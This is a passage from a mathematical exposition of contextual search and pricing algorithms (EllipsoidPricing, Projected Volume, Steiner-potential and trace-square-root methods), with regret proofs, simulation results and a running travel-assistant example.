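The proof bounds the volume of the ellipsoid from above and below. The upper bound comes from Khachiyan's method. Cutting a ball in half and enclosing the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid multiplies one radius by d/(d + 1) and the others by d/√(d² − 1), so the volume is multiplied by at most e^(−1/(2d)). Every ellipsoid is a stretched ball, and stretching doesn't change ratios of volumes, so the same bound applies to every cut. After n tests, the volume is at most e^(−n/(2d)) times its starting value.

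As the table shows, a small volume doesn't guarantee small widths. Cohen and colleagues therefore need a lower bound on the smallest radius. They get it from two facts about how the eigenvalues of A change:

- A single test multiplies the smallest radius by d/(d + 1) at worst. This happens when the context points straight along the shortest axis.
- Once the smallest radius is ε/(20d) or less, no further test can shrink it.

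The second fact depends on the rule for exploiting. If a context points mostly along very short axes, its width is below ε, so the learner exploits and makes no cut. A context that leads to a test must get nearly all its width from longer axes. The cut shortens the ellipsoid in those directions, and the rounding stretches it slightly in the others, including the shortest one.

Together, the two facts mean that the smallest radius never falls below d/(d + 1) × ε/(20d), which is ε/(20(d + 1)). If every radius is at least that long, the volume is at least (ε/(20(d + 1)))^d times that of a ball of radius 1. The initial volume was at most R^d times that of the same ball. So after n tests,

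(ε/(20R(d + 1)))^d ≤ e^(−n/2d).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives n ≤ 2d² ln(20R(d + 1)/ε). In the example with two tasks, the limit is 69 tests, and 42 took place.

Each test adds at most R, the highest possible threshold, to the regret. Each exploit price adds at most ε, because it is within ε of the highest threshold still possible. The total regret is therefore at most 2Rd² ln(20R(d + 1)/ε) + Tε. Lowering ε reduces the loss from exploiting but means more tests. Cohen and colleagues set ε = Rd²/T, which gives regret O(Rd² ln(T/d)).

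For a million rounds and R = 1, the bounds are:

| Features | Tolerance ε | Most tests possible | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000009 | 288 | 297 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 11,091 | 11,491 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 244,320 | 254,320 |

So the travel assistant would test its user at most 288 times in a million tasks. With 100 features, the limit rises to almost a quarter of the tasks. That is a lot of oversteps for a user to put up with, though the real number may be much lower.

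The tolerance depends on T, which an assistant won't usually know. Cohen and colleagues therefore restart the algorithm in phases of 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 rounds and so on, with a smaller tolerance each time. Each restart discards what the algorithm has learned, but the phases grow so fast that the last one dominates the total regret, which is still O(Rd² ln T).

### Tests on simulated buyers

Cohen and colleagues tested EllipsoidPricing on simulated buyers. Finding the worst sequence of contexts is very hard, so they drew the contexts and the value vector at random from a normal distribution, made every entry positive and scaled the vectors to length 1. They used 5 to 30 features and 100 to 50,000 rounds. At first the regret grew roughly in proportion to T, because the algorithm was mostly testing. Later it grew in proportion to ln T, as the theorem predicts. Other distributions, including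 one with yes-or-no features, gave similar results.

Another experiment used 15 features, averaged results over 100 runs, and changed the contexts halfway through. In one version, about half the features were zero until then. The algorithm had almost stopped testing by the halfway point, but it started again when the new features appeared and kept its regret low.

They also compared the algorithm with EXP4, a general method for learning from the rewards of one's own choices. EXP4 keeps a score for every value vector on a grid that grows exponentially with d, so they could only use a few features. The table shows how much less regret EllipsoidPricing had over 50,000 rounds when the buyers' values also contained random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

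| Features | Reduction in regret | Reduction per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,450 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 18,955 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 23,855 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 30,235 | 0.60 |

EllipsoidPricing also beat EXP4 when the errors were removed. Cohen and colleagues expected this, since EXP4 doesn't use the fact that a refused price rules out half the ellipsoid. A comparison with PolytopePricing would have been more informative, because the exponential bound concerns the worst sequence of contexts, and we can't infer from it which algorithm does better on ordinary ones.

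Niu and colleagues ran the same algorithm on larger problems and measured its total regret as a share of the total value of the products. In a simulated market for statistics about people's film ratings, with 100 features and 100,000 rounds, the share was 8.48%. The theoretical limit for these settings is about 258,000 tests, which is more than the number of rounds. The guarantee is therefore uninformative here, and the algorithm performed far better than it guarantees.

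They also used records of 74,111 Airbnb bookings, fitted a formula with 55 features to the logarithm of the price, and treated its coefficients as the true θ. The algorithm still works with logarithms, because a yes or no about a price is also a yes or no about its logarithm. The regret was 4.57% of the total value. But the formula generated the reactions, not real guests, so the result doesn't show that people's values are linear in the features.

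In their test on advertising data, only 23 of 1,024 features affected an advertisement's value. Regret after 100,000 rounds was 8.04% with all 1,024 features and 0.89% without the irrelevant ones. An assistant that tracks a thousand features of each task would similarly use most of its early tests to find out which ones its user doesn't care about.

The algorithm was also fast. A version that handles minimum prices took about 0.1 milliseconds per round with 100 features. Niu and colleagues consider the exact polytope too slow for setting prices in real time.

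### What the learner gains by keeping vectors it has ruled out

Each time the learner rounds up, it readmits value vectors that the user's reactions have already excluded. In small problems, this wastes tests. For the two alternating tasks, a learner with the exact knowledge set would need at most 16 tests, eight for each, instead of 42. The ellipsoid also makes exploit prices lower than necessary, so the assistant acts more cautiously than its evidence justifies.

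Rounding gives the learner a shape without corners. Every test removes half the ellipsoid, and even after the rounding the volume falls by a fixed fraction, whatever the contexts are. The exact set has no such guarantee, and the difference is large when there are many features. With 400 features and a tolerance of R/1,000, EllipsoidPricing makes at most about five million tests, while PolytopePricing can get 30 billion refusals before it makes any real progress. With 100 features, the sequence in the proof forces only about 1,500 refusals per cycle, so the theorems don't show that rounding is better in that case.

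Rounding up never removes the true θ, because the new ellipsoid contains everything left after the cut. The exploit price is therefore always safe if the answers are truthful.

A learner can also keep both an ellipsoid and a polytope. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (Feng and Rezaeimoghadam, 2026) uses ellipsoids to decide when to test and a tighter polytope to set the exploit price. It does this at several scales at once because the values in its model change over time.

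The regret bound for EllipsoidPricing is well above the one that Liu and colleagues later achieved. One of the two factors of d in the ellipsoid bound comes from the rounding. With 20 features, a cut removes half the volume, but the rounding adds almost all of it back, so the net reduction is 2.5%. A learner that kept the full reduction from each cut could save a factor of d, but it would need another way to handle a knowledge set that becomes very thin.

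## Projected volume: cutting only where uncertainty remains

Lobel and colleagues' Projected Volume algorithm removes one of the two factors of d from the ellipsoid bound. Under the ε-ball loss, it makes O(d log(d/ε)) mistakes, compared with O(d² log(d/ε)) for EllipsoidPricing. Projected Volume keeps the exact knowledge set and chooses each level based on the directions in which the set is still wide. A *direction* here is a context of length 1, either a single feature or a mixture, such as 0.6 of urgency and 0.8 of reversibility.

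### Cutting through the centroid

The *centroid* of a set is its average point, on which a cardboard cut-out of the set would balance. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that, for any number of features, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) gives a sharper bound of (d/(d+1))^d for d features, which is 4/9 for two features and falls towards 1/e as d grows. A triangle reaches the 4/9 bound when the cut is parallel to one side. The cut makes a smaller triangle of the same shape, with sides 2/3 as long and therefore 4/9 of the area.

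This suggests a simple rule of choosing the level y = x·z, where z is the centroid, so that the cut passes through z. With 20 features, every reaction then removes at least 37.7% of the volume, while EllipsoidPricing may need about 19 tests to remove as much. However, the rule is not close to the best possible. Lobel and colleagues prove that its worst-case regret is Ω(d² log(1/(ε√d))), so it still has the factor of d² that it was supposed to avoid.

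### How a spike misleads the centroid

The rule fails because a small volume doesn't guarantee small widths, as the thin rectangle in the first section showed. If the next context points along that rectangle, a cut through the centroid halves its length. Nature can make the rule perform even worse by first turning the rectangle into a spike.

Suppose the travel assistant again starts with two weights between 0 and 1, on urgency and reversibility, and ε is 0.1. The first 15 tasks are very urgent and impossible to undo, with x = (1, 0). Choosing the midpoint each time narrows the first weight to a range of about 0.00003, which leaves a very thin rectangle. The next task is almost the same but very slightly reversible, with x = (1, 0.00003). The cut now runs along the rectangle's diagonal, and a "too much" leaves a triangle with half the area, in which the second weight could still be anything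 from 0 to 1. The assistant already knew this threshold to within 0.0001, so the level it chose was not a mistake.

The triangle is widest at the bottom, where the second weight is 0, and narrows to a point at the top, so its centroid is only a third of the way up. Suppose the true second weight is 0.95, near the tip, and all the following tasks have x = (0, 1). The centroid rule gives levels of 0.33, 0.56, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.87, and the user says "fine" every time. The first four levels are mistakes. Each "fine" removes 5/9 of the remaining area but only a third of the remaining range of the second weight.

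Spikes with more features are worse. If a spike involves k features and the learner already knows all but one of them almost exactly, the centroid is only 1/(k+1) of the way up. The table shows how much one "fine" removes and how many "fine" reactions in a row it takes to reduce the width from 1 to 0.01.

| Features in the spike | Volume removed | Width removed | "Fine" answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
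| 1 | 50% | 50% | 7 |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 12 |
| 3 | 58% | 25% | 17 |
| 10 | 61% | 9% | 49 |
| 20 | 62% | 5% | 95 |

As the number of features grows, each cut removes more volume and less of the width that matters. Nature can repeat this for one feature after another. Once the current spike is short enough, a single slanted cut joins a new feature to it, and a few more cuts trim the result to a new spike at least 1/4 high. A spike with k features leads to about k log(1/ε) mistakes, and summing these for k from 1 to d − 1 gives order d² log(1/ε). The bound contains √d because the box of possible weights must fit inside a ball of radius 1. According to Lobel and colleagues, choosing levels that split the volume exactly in half fails in the same way.

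### The algorithm

Projected Volume keeps a list of directions in which the knowledge set is already very thin, and it ignores how the set tapers in those directions. "Very thin" means a width of at most δ, which is ε²/(16d(d+1)²) or less. The learner starts with an empty list and a knowledge set that contains every θ of length at most 1. Each round then goes like this:

1. Build a cylinder around the knowledge set. In the directions perpendicular to everything on the list, the cylinder has the same outline as the set. In each listed direction, it extends all the way from the set's lowest value to its highest, whatever the values in the other directions. Lobel and colleagues call this step *cylindrification*.
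2. Find the cylinder's centroid z and choose the level y = x·z.
3. Cut the knowledge set according to the reaction.
4. If the set now has a width of at most δ in some direction perpendicular to everything on the list, add that direction. Repeat until there are no more.

In the example, δ is about 0.000035, so urgency, the direction (1, 0), joins the list after the fifteenth task. Cylindrification then turns the triangle back into a rectangle, whose centroid is halfway up. On the tasks with x = (0, 1), the assistant tries 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and only the first two levels are mistakes. Each "fine" halves the width, as it would for a spike with 20 features.

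Like the ellipsoid, the cylinder contains value vectors that the user's reactions have already excluded. But the learner uses the cylinder only to choose the level and then cuts the original knowledge set, so excluded vectors never come back. The learner can therefore cut after every reaction, while EllipsoidPricing has to ignore some reactions.

### Why the projected volume is the right potential

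The *projection* of the knowledge set is its shadow on the directions that are not on the list. Lobel and colleagues use the volume of this shadow as their potential. While the list is empty, this volume equals the ordinary volume of the knowledge set. In the triangle, the projected volume is the length of the range for the second weight.

If the cylinder's width in the current context is at most ε, the level cannot be a mistake. If it is more than ε, the listed directions are far too thin to account for it, so almost all of it comes from the unlisted ones, and the cut goes almost straight across the shadow. For example, suppose the set is a rectangle 1 long and 0.00003 wide, and the task is x = (0.99, 0.14). The width along x is 0.14, and a cut through the middle slants so little that the remaining shadow is at most 0.5001 long.

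The cylinder's centroid also lies directly above the shadow's centroid, which is generally not true of the original set's centroid. The cut therefore passes very close to the shadow's centroid. Lobel and colleagues prove a version of Grünbaum's theorem for cuts that pass near the centroid but not exactly through it, which guarantees that the shadow loses at least 1/e² of its volume, about 13.5%.

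When a direction joins the list, the shadow loses a dimension and its volume can jump. In the example, the potential went from an area of 0.00003 to a length of 1 when urgency joined. The size of the jump is limited because the set was wider than δ in every unlisted direction just before:

- A convex set that wide contains a ball of diameter δ/d, so somewhere it is at least δ/d thick in the direction that is about to join the list.
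- Now let the set sink onto a flat floor, so that every vertical line through it keeps its length but starts at height 0. The volume doesn't change and the set stays convex.
- The sunken set contains a cone whose base is the new shadow and whose height is δ/d. The formula for the volume of a cone then shows that the new shadow has at most d(d+1)/δ times the volume of the old one.

The cut that puts a direction on the list might also make the set much thinner than δ. Lobel and colleagues address this by proving a directional form of Grünbaum's theorem, showing that a cut through a set's centroid leaves at least 1/(d+1) of its width in every direction. This adds a factor of d + 1 to the possible jump. The theorem covers cuts through the set's own centroid, but the algorithm cuts through the cylinder's. The regret bound still holds because the new shadow lies inside the corresponding shadow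 of the set before the cut, which was wider than δ. This comparison discards the progress from at most d cuts.

At most d directions can join the list, so there are at most d jumps. As long as any direction is missing from it, the shadow's volume is at least of order (δ/d)^(2d). If N is the number of rounds in which the width was more than ε, then, ignoring constants,

(δ/d)^(2d) ≤ (d(d+1)²/δ)^d × (1 − 1/e²)^N.

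Taking logarithms gives N = O(d log(d/δ)). Since δ depends only on powers of ε and d, this is the same as O(d log(d/ε)). Once the list has d directions, the width in every context is at most dδ, which is less than ε, so the learner never makes another mistake.

### How close this is to the best possible

The lower bound comes from d binary searches. Suppose the learner initially knows only that each weight lies in an interval of length 1/√d. Nature shows the features one at a time, as in the lower bound for pricing, so the learner has to search each interval separately. Each search can force on the order of log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes, for a total of Ω(d log(1/(ε√d))). The bound holds even if the learner knows the contexts in advance, or if nature draws the features at random.

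Projected Volume is therefore within a factor of log d of the best possible rate. *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (2022) later removed that factor with an algorithm that makes O(d log(1/ε)) mistakes when all answers are truthful.

The constants are much less impressive than the rates. For ε = 0.01, the table shows how many mistakes nature can force with the d binary searches and the most each algorithm can make according to its proof. The last column comes from putting numbers into the argument above.

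| Features | Mistakes nature can force | EllipsoidPricing, at most | Projected Volume, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 161 | about 370 |
| 20 | 60 | 8,516 | about 3,500 |
| 100 | 200 | 244,320 | about 22,000 |

With three features, like the travel assistant's, the ellipsoid has the better guarantee. With 100 features, Projected Volume's guarantee is about 11 times better, but it still allows about 110 times as many mistakes as nature can force this way.

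A seller can also use the algorithm by setting ε to 1/T and charging the exploit price whenever the width is below ε. The regret is O(d log(dT)), compared with O(d² log(T/d)) for EllipsoidPricing. Lobel and colleagues left open whether the log log T rate for a single feature could extend to many features. Liu and colleagues later showed that it could.

### Finding the centroid

Projected Volume takes much more computing than EllipsoidPricing because it needs a centroid in every round. Computing a centroid exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. However, *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026) notes that the exact centroid of a polytope takes little computing with up to three features, so the travel assistant could compute it.

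With more features, the learner can estimate the centroid by taking a random walk through the set and averaging the points it visits. We don't know an efficient way to find the thin directions exactly either, so Lobel and colleagues fit an ellipsoid inside the set and check its shortest axis. With 20 features, the ellipsoid may be up to 94 times narrower than the set, so the learner may add a direction to the list late. They prove that the O(d log(d/ε)) bound still holds with both approximations, and that the running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

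A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical, though. To get within a distance ρ of the centroid, the walk takes about d⁴/ρ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the proof uses an extremely small ρ. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, each centroid would take about 10²⁹ steps. Nearly all of this precision is required only by the argument about widths. For the argument about volume, ρ = ε/(8(d+1)²) is enough, but each centroid would still take about 56 billion steps.

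Much rougher estimates of the centroid would probably work. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) describes a theorem by Bertsimas and Vempala about sets rescaled so that their points have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A cut within 0.18 of such a set's centroid still removes at least 18% of the volume. Even so, Lobel and colleagues consider the centroid step computationally demanding, and they left finding a faster algorithm with a similar guarantee to future work.

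### Why optimisation doesn't need the cylinder

The centroid rule comes from optimisation, where Levin and Newman discovered it independently in 1965. The aim there is to find the lowest point of a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. The learner picks a point and finds out the slope there, which rules out everything on the uphill side. Methods that do this are called cutting-plane methods. According to *Convex Optimization* (2014), the centroid rule gets within ε of the minimum after O(d log(1/ε)) queries, while the ellipsoid method takes O(d² log(1/ε)). So in optimisation, the centroid rule needs fewer queries by a full factor of d, without using any cylinder.

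Volume is enough there because the learner only has to find one good point. Shrinking the initial set towards the minimum until it is ε times as long in every direction gives a copy with ε^d of the original volume, and every point in the copy is nearly as good as the minimum. Once the remaining set has less volume than this copy, some cut must have removed a point of the copy. A cut removes only points that are worse than the one the learner queried, so that query must have been nearly optimal too, even if the remaining set is long and thin. But an assistant can't stop after finding one good level, because the next task may point along the set's longest side.

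The order of events also differs. In optimisation, the learner chooses a point and then learns the direction of the cut, so its choice can influence that direction. In contextual search, the context comes first and fixes the direction, as Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*. If the set is wide in some direction, the learner has to wait for a context that points that way, and cuts in other directions may distort the set in the meantime.

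Faster cutting-plane methods don't solve this problem. Vaidya's 1989 method replaces the centroid with a centre that is much easier to compute, but it also measures progress by volume. Lobel and colleagues argue that it would have at least as much regret as the centroid rule.

Gollapudi and colleagues study a related problem in which a navigation service recommends a route and sees which route the driver takes. The direction of the cut depends on the difference between the two routes, so the service can't know it before making its recommendation. Gollapudi and colleagues achieve regret O(d log T) by padding the knowledge set by 1/T on all sides before finding its centroid. The padding also stops very thin directions from distorting the result. Without it, the best bound they can prove for the centroid rule is exp(O(d log d)), and they don't know whether the regret can be that large.

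## Total loss that does not grow with time

Under the symmetric loss, a learner can keep its total loss below a fixed limit even with many features, as binary search does with one, but the mistake counts in the previous section don't prove this. Projected Volume uses a single tolerance ε. Once every width is below ε, its guarantee still allows a loss of almost ε in every later round, and lowering ε to 1/T puts a factor of log T back into the bound.

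To avoid that factor, a learner has to make progress at every scale at once. If it missed by more than ε at most d log(d/ε) times, for every ε simultaneously, most of its misses would be tiny and their sizes would add up to only about d log d.

### Perimeter and area

With two features, area fails as a potential for thin rectangles and perimeter fails for pointed slivers, which is why Paes Leme and Schneider use both. In each round, their learner measures w, which is half the width in the current context, and h, the length of the line that a cut at the midpoint would make through the knowledge set. It then picks one of two levels:

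- If w is at least h, it chooses the midpoint. The cut removes a stretch of boundary that runs from the line to the far end of the set and back, which is at least 2w long, and replaces it with a line of length h. The perimeter therefore falls by at least w, and the loss is at most w.
- If w is less than h, it chooses the level that halves the area. The set contains two triangles with base h and height w, one on each side of the line, so its area is more than w². Halving the area reduces its square root by 29%, which is more than 0.29w. The loss is at most 2w.

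The potential is the perimeter plus 6.83 times the square root of the area, and in every round it falls by at least that round's loss. For the travel assistant with two weights between 0 and 1, it starts at 4 + 6.83 = 10.83. The assistant therefore loses at most 10.83 in total, however many tasks it gets and whatever they are.

A diamond with diagonals of 1 and 0.01 shows why the learner needs the second rule. If the context points along the short diagonal, the cut runs along the long one. The loss can be 0.005, but the perimeter falls by only 0.00005. The square root of the area falls from 0.071 to 0.050, a drop much larger than the loss.

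### Intrinsic volumes

With more features, the learner needs a measure between perimeter and volume. Paes Leme and Schneider found one in integral geometry, the study of measures of a shape that stay the same when the shape moves or turns.

If we expand a flat convex shape to include every point within a distance z of it, its new area is the old area, plus the perimeter times z, plus πz². Jakob Steiner showed that in d dimensions, the volume of the expanded shape is likewise a polynomial of degree d in z. Apart from some fixed constants, the coefficients of this polynomial are the *intrinsic volumes* of the original shape, V₀ to V_d. V_d is the ordinary volume, V_{d−1} is half the surface area, V₁ is proportional to the average width, and V₀ is always 1.

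For a box, V_j is the sum of all products of j different sides. If an assistant is unsure of three weights by 1, 0.5 and 0.01, then V₁ is 1.51, V₂ is 0.515 and V₃, the volume, is 0.005. The volume is tiny, but we can see from V₁ that the assistant still has a lot to learn.

In each round, Paes Leme and Schneider's algorithm picks one j and chooses the level that gives both sides of the cut the same V_j. It uses V₁ when the set is long in the direction of the context, and higher values of j as the set gets thinner in that direction. The V_j of the two sides add up to more than the original V_j, because both sides include the cut surface. (With two features, the cut line counts toward the perimeter of both sides.) The algorithm picks j so that the cut surface is small enough for V_j to fall by at least a quarter. The potential is the sum of i² times the i-th root of V_i, for i from 1 to d.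 Each root is a length, so it can be compared with the loss.

This gives a total loss of O(d⁴). The proof is slightly loose because it bounds the i-th root of V_i for the starting cube by O(d) throughout. The root is at most ed/i, and using this bound improves the total loss to O(d³) for the same algorithm.

Simpler rules also have bounded total loss, but their bounds grow much faster with the number of features, d. Paes Leme and Schneider prove that always choosing the midpoint loses at most 2^O(d) under the symmetric loss. On the tasks that made PolytopePricing fail, this rule can lose 2^Ω(d). For the rule that always halves the volume, they prove a bound of 2^O(d log d).

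The pricing algorithm combines intrinsic volumes with the cautious search for a single feature. It divides the possible values of each V_j into ranges that shrink doubly exponentially, like the steps of that search. It chooses a price low enough that a refusal pushes some V_j into its next range, while each sale reduces that V_j by a fixed amount. Each of the d measures has O(d log log(dT)) ranges, and the sales in one range add O(d²) regret in total, so the total regret is O(d⁴ log log(dT)).

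### Inflating the knowledge set

Liu and colleagues replaced the d separate measures with the inflated volume, which they call the Steiner potential. The radius z determines which measure contributes most to it. For a rectangle 1 long and 0.01 wide, inflating by 0.0625 gives an area of 0.149, and 85% of that comes from the perimeter term. Inflating by 0.001 gives an area of 0.012, and 83% of that is the rectangle's own area. A learner that picks z according to the width therefore doesn't have to choose explicitly between perimeter and area.

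Each round of their algorithm goes like this:

1. Find the largest whole number i for which the width in context x is at most 2^(−i).
2. Set z to 2^(−i)/(8d) and inflate the knowledge set by z.
3. Choose the level that splits the inflated set into two halves of equal volume.
4. Cut the original knowledge set according to the reaction.

The centroid rule made poor guesses on the spike from the previous section because the triangle tapers. The triangle is only 0.00003 wide at its base, so inflating it by 1/16 turns it into a rounded bar about 0.125 wide from top to bottom, and the taper hardly matters. The learner then tries about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, as Projected Volume does, but it doesn't need a list of thin directions.

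### Why the inflated volume falls by a quarter

The central lemma is that every reaction reduces the volume of the inflated set, at the scale the learner has just used, to at most 3/4 of what it was. More than half can remain because the level splits the inflated set in half, but the learner cuts the original set. Inflating what is left extends it back past the cut by z.

Let C be the size of the inflated set's largest cross-section parallel to the cut. The part that sticks out is at most z thick, so its volume is at most zC. The inflated set also contains two cones that share this cross-section as their base and point in opposite directions. Their heights add up to more than 4dz, because the width is more than half of 2^(−i). In d dimensions, a cone has 1/d of the volume of a cylinder with the same base and height, so the two cones together have volume at least 4zC. The part that sticks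 out is therefore at most a quarter of the inflated set, and at most 1/2 + 1/4 remains.

The volume can't keep falling forever. The true θ is always in the knowledge set, so the inflated set always contains a ball of radius z around it. The learner can therefore use scale i at most O(d log(1/z)) times. Each of those rounds loses at most 2^(−i), and log(1/z) is of order i + log d, so the total loss is at most of order

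Σ 2^(−i) · d(i + log d) = O(d log d).

The sum is finite because the loss halves from one scale to the next while the number of rounds grows only slowly. The factor of log d comes from the cones, which taper more sharply with more features, so the learner has to use a smaller z.

Liu and colleagues also used this idea to learn functions other than weighted sums. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and T, but in each round it has to estimate the volume of an inflated set with up to T flat sides.

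### The cautious version for pricing

Halving is too risky under the pricing loss because half the attempts could end in refusals, so Liu and colleagues choose a level with only a small part of the inflated set below it. This part is 1/4 of the volume when the width is just under 1/16, 1/16 when the width is just under 1/256, and 1/256 when the width is just under 1/65,536. The learner then lowers the level by z as a safety margin. Once the width is at most 1/T, the learner always chooses the lowest threshold the knowledge set allows.

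A refusal makes a lot of progress because it leaves only the small part. Each scale can have about 6d refusals, plus an extra O(d log d) term that halves from one scale to the next. The scales shrink so quickly that there are only O(log log T) of them, or about five for a million rounds. Accepted levels remove little volume and there can be many of them, but each loses at most the width, and together they add only O(d log d). The total regret is O(d log log T + d log d).

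For a fixed number of features, no algorithm can have a better growth rate, but the regret still grows without limit. Under the symmetric loss, the total loss doesn't have to depend on T.

### An estimate and a matrix

In November 2026, Cosson and colleagues reduced the symmetric bound from O(d log d) to 12√d with an algorithm that doesn't keep a knowledge set. It stores a vector m, which is its current estimate of θ, and a d × d matrix R, which records how unsure it is in each direction. The learner starts with m = 0 and sets R to 1/√d times the identity matrix. It knows only that θ has length at most 1. Each round then goes like this:

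1. Compute u = Rx, its length r, and a = x·u. The estimated threshold is x·m.
2. Toss a fair coin to get s = 1 or s = −1, and choose the level y = x·m + s·r/2.
3. Write the reaction as Y = 1 for a yes and Y = −1 for a no.
4. Replace m with m + Y·r/(a(3 − sY)) × u.
5. Replace R with R + sY/(a(3 − sY)) × uu′.

The learner tries a level either r/2 above its estimate or r/2 below it. If the user accepts the higher level or refuses the lower one, the threshold is further from the estimate than the learner allowed for, so the estimate moves to the level just tried and r grows by half. The other two outcomes are less surprising, so the estimate moves by only r/4, up if the user accepted and down if the user refused, and r shrinks by a quarter.

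Suppose there are two features and the first task has x = (1, 0). Both diagonal entries of R start at 0.707, so r is 0.707 and the level is either 0.354 or −0.354. There are four possible outcomes:

| Level | Reaction | First entry of m | First entry of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.354 | fine | 0.354 | 1.061 |
| 0.354 | too much | −0.177 | 0.530 |
| −0.354 | fine | 0.177 | 0.530 |
| −0.354 | too much | −0.354 | 1.061 |

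The second entry of m stays at 0 and the second diagonal entry of R stays at 0.707, because the task gives no information about the second weight. In EllipsoidPricing, a cut like this would also stretch the ellipse along the second feature, which is why that algorithm needs a tolerance. The new algorithm has no tolerance and doesn't need T as an input.

The learner needs the coin because it can't tell how wrong its estimate is by trying only one level. If it always tried its estimate, it would get the same "fine" whether the threshold was slightly or much higher. If it always tried the higher level, it would get the same "too much" whether the threshold was slightly below that level or far below both. Nature chooses the task before the toss, so its choice can't depend on which level the learner tries.

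### Why θ can be outside the ellipsoid

The vector m and the matrix R describe an ellipsoid, centred at m, whose radii are the eigenvalues of R. In the example, the ellipsoid starts as a disc of radius 0.707. The travel assistant's true weights on urgency and reversibility, 0.7 and 0.4, form a vector of length 0.806, so they are outside the disc before the first task.

EllipsoidPricing could not recover if its ellipsoid missed θ, because it treats everything outside the ellipsoid as impossible. In the new algorithm, the ellipsoid only summarizes the learner's uncertainty. It can miss θ for a while, and it expands when the reactions show that it is too small. The learner never rules out a value vector for good, which is useful when people make mistakes, but the 12√d guarantee assumes truthful answers. For answers with random errors, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization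 and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) proves a bound for a different algorithm. That bound doesn't depend on T either.

### Why the total loss is at most 12√d

The potential for this algorithm is

Φ = Tr R + (θ − m)′R⁻¹(θ − m).

Tr R, the trace of R, is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the ellipsoid's radii. It measures how unsure the learner is. The second term measures how far θ is from the estimate, relative to the uncertainty in that direction. If R shrinks while the estimate is still far off, the first term falls but the second rises, so the learner can't reduce Φ just by becoming overconfident.

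With one feature, the potential is r + g²/r, where g is the distance between the threshold and the estimate. There are two cases:

- If g is less than r/2, the threshold lies between the two levels, and r shrinks whichever one the learner tries. On average the potential falls by r/6 − g²/(3r), which is at least r/12. The average loss is r/2.
- If g is at least r/2, the potential falls on average by at least 2g/3 − r/4, which is at least g/6. The average loss is g.

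So the average loss is at most six times the average fall in the potential. For example, suppose the true first weight is 0.7. The potential for the first feature starts at 1.40. It falls to 1.17 if the coin picks the higher level and to 1.05 if it picks the lower one, so the average fall is 0.29. The average loss is 0.70, well below the limit of 6 × 0.29 = 1.74.

Cosson and colleagues show that the general case reduces to the one-feature case. The change in Φ equals r/a times the change in the one-feature potential for the current context, and r/a is at least 1 because x has length at most 1. At the start, Tr R is √d and the second term is at most √d, so Φ starts at no more than 2√d. Φ is never negative, so the expected total loss is at most 6 × 2√d = 12√d. The learner never computes Φ, which depends on the unknown θ.

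The table compares this with the loss nature can force and with the Steiner-potential algorithm. The figures for that algorithm come from putting numbers into the argument about cones.

| Features | Nature can force | New algorithm, at most | Steiner potential, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 21 | about 135 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 54 | about 1,410 |
| 100 | 10 | 120 | about 9,300 |

With three features, the travel assistant would miss the threshold by at most 0.00002 per task on average over a million tasks. But for a single feature with a weight between −1 and 1, the bound allows a total loss of 12, while binary search loses at most 2.

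The algorithm is also very fast. Each round takes O(d²) operations, mainly to multiply a matrix by a vector and update the matrix. With 20 features, that multiplication involves 400 products, whereas even the less precise version of the centroid step in Projected Volume took about 56 billion steps.

A bounded total loss also limits the number of large misses. On average, with d features, at most 12√d/ε levels can miss by more than ε. For ε = 0.01, this is about 2,100 levels with three features and 12,000 with 100. Projected Volume's bound is lower with three features, at about 370, but higher with 100, at about 22,000. For a fixed number of features, its bound is also lower when ε is very small, because it grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

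However, the user can still say "too much" often when the total loss is small. Whenever the threshold lies between the two levels, the learner oversteps with probability 1/2, even after a million rounds. Under the symmetric loss this does no harm, because the oversteps become tiny. But a user who cancels the task after every overstep might lose about half of all tasks, so this algorithm is a poor choice under the pricing loss.

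### Learning from a prior

Cosson and colleagues arrived at the two levels by studying an easier version of the problem, in which the learner knows the probability distribution that θ comes from. An assistant might have such a *prior* from experience with earlier users. After each reaction, the learner updates this distribution by Bayes' rule. It then computes the mean and standard deviation σ of the current threshold and tries a level σ/2 above or below the mean, again with equal chances.

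One reaction reduces the standard deviation σ of the threshold by at least 1/24 on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. Values within σ/2 of the mean account for at most a quarter of the variance, so values further out on at least one side must account for much of it. If those outer values are likely, finding out whether the threshold is among them shifts the mean a lot. If they are unlikely, the reaction will probably rule them out, which leaves a much narrower distribution.

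This version uses the potential Tr √Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of θ. This is the *trace-square-root potential* of the paper's title, and it equals the sum of the standard deviations along the principal axes of the distribution. In expectation, it falls by at least as much as the standard deviation of the current threshold does. Since the average loss in a round is at most σ, the average total loss is at most 24 Tr √Σ.

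This bound depends on the learner's initial uncertainty about the weights, not on the number of features. Suppose an assistant tracks 100 independent features and has learned from earlier users that 95 of the weights have a standard deviation of 0.001 and the other five have a standard deviation of 0.3. Tr √Σ is then about 1.6, and the expected total loss is at most 38, compared with 120 without a prior. This limit applies to the average over users drawn from the prior, so the loss could be higher for a user whose values are very unusual.

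The two potentials are closely related. If we average Φ over the prior and choose the m and R that minimize the result, we get exactly 2 Tr √Σ. The best m is the mean of the prior, and the best R is the square root of its covariance matrix. The worst-case algorithm can therefore use m and R in place of a full probability distribution.

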